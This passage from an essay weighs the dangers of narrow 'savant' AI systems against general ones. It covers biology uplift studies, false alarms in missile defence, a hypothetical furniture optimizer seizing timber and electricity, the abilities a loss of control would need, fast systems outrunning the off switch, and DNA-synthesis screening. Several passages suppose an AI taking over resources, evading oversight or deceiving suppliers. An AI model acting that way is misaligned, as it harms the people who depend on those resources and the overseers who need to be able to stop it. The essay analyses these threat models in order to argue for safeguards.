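Evidence on how much general systems help amateurs is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study, novices with such models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Some researchers think people overstate how hard the laboratory work is. Either way, a ban on general systems would do little to stop experts and well-funded groups, who can operate the narrow tools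 without help.

### When the machine's ignorance is the danger

A savant can also cause a catastrophe that nobody wants. Bundy thinks the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb, partly because people see a machine excel at one task and assume it is intelligent in general. He thinks such machines usually endanger individuals rather than humanity, unless they have the power to launch weapons of mass destruction.

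The United States came close to building such a system after 1983, when Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy the missiles within seconds, before anyone could check the alarm. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely outcome was a nuclear war started by a false alarm. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but each time a person was able to stop the retaliation. British defence scientists working on the project privately agreed with Bundy's group, and the plan quietly became a saner one.

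Good sensors would not have been enough. Suppose a real attack comes once a century on average, and the sensors never miss one but raise two false alarms a year. Then only about one alarm in 200 is real. An officer who receives an alarm can consider whether the two countries are in a crisis, or whether anyone would start a war with only five missiles. A machine that can only recognize launches in satellite data can't take either into account, so making it narrower would increase the danger of acting on a false alarm.

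Bundy wants AI systems to have an internal model of their own limits, so that they can warn users when a task is beyond them. A system can have such a model without the knowledge of its own situation that helps a machine outwit people. For example, a missile detector can flag a signal as unlike anything in its training data even if it has no information about its owner or off switch.

Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, raises a different worry about simple machines, which he calls "dumb optimizers". One with the goal of producing furniture might work out that it could produce vastly more by taking over resources that people need to survive. Price doubts that an automated furniture factory would be any safer for being unable to do philosophy. He thinks what matters is how well a machine can control its environment, not whether it thinks as people do.

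Price is right about philosophy, but a savant lacks abilities that his machine would need. The machine would have to plan far beyond furniture to see that it should take over a country's timber or electricity, and it would have to anticipate how sawmills, power companies and governments would try to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar requirements for a loss of control, including the abilities to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and prevent people from taking countermeasures. Price's machine is therefore dumb only in its goals, whereas a furniture-making savant might order an enormous amount of timber, only for its owner's bank to refuse the payment.

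It could still do serious harm with resources that people had already given it. If the factory's owner let it pump unlimited groundwater, for example, the water table could fall a little each year until the wells in a nearby town ran dry. The machine wouldn't need to outwit anyone, because nobody would oppose it until the damage was done.

### Whether people could step in

A defender of savants can reply that people facing any of these dangers can still notice the harm, object and switch the machine off. This is a good reply in the groundwater case, because the damage takes years, anyone can measure the depth of a well, and the machine won't falsify the readings or persuade the council to ignore them. The townspeople may still lose the argument, but they would lose it to an owner who profits from the factory rather than to the machine.

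The reply is much weaker when events are fast. Bundy mentions the 2010 "flash crash", which showed how vulnerable a financial system is when secret, competing and extremely fast programs run it. If a program makes 1,000 trades a second and its owner takes five minutes to realise something is wrong, it will have made 300,000 trades before she reaches the switch. She could add a rule to stop it automatically after a certain loss, but she would have to choose the rule before she knew what might go wrong. A missile defence system is harder to protect this way, because an automatic stop could also disable it during a real attack.

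A hostile user who controls the off switch doesn't want to use it. Other people may not know that the machine exists, and if the user downloaded an open-source model, its developer can't take it back. Even if the police find the computer, switching it off will not stop a disease that is already spreading.

People would then have to intervene somewhere other than the machine. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises nine measures from RAND, including restricting access to dangerous information and materials, watching for signs that someone is preparing an attack, and improving public health. Good preparation for an epidemic might also deter attackers, because they would have less to gain.

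Suppliers of synthetic DNA are one place to intervene, because a biological design is harmless until somebody makes it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a White House policy of November 2026 requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the order. The policy doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding, and current screening might miss some sequences designed by AI.

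Sotos argues that such physical controls would be worth having even against a superintelligence, because it too would need materials that take time to obtain. A supplier who refuses a dangerous order would stop both a malicious person with a savant and a superintelligence that couldn't deceive the supplier or find another one.
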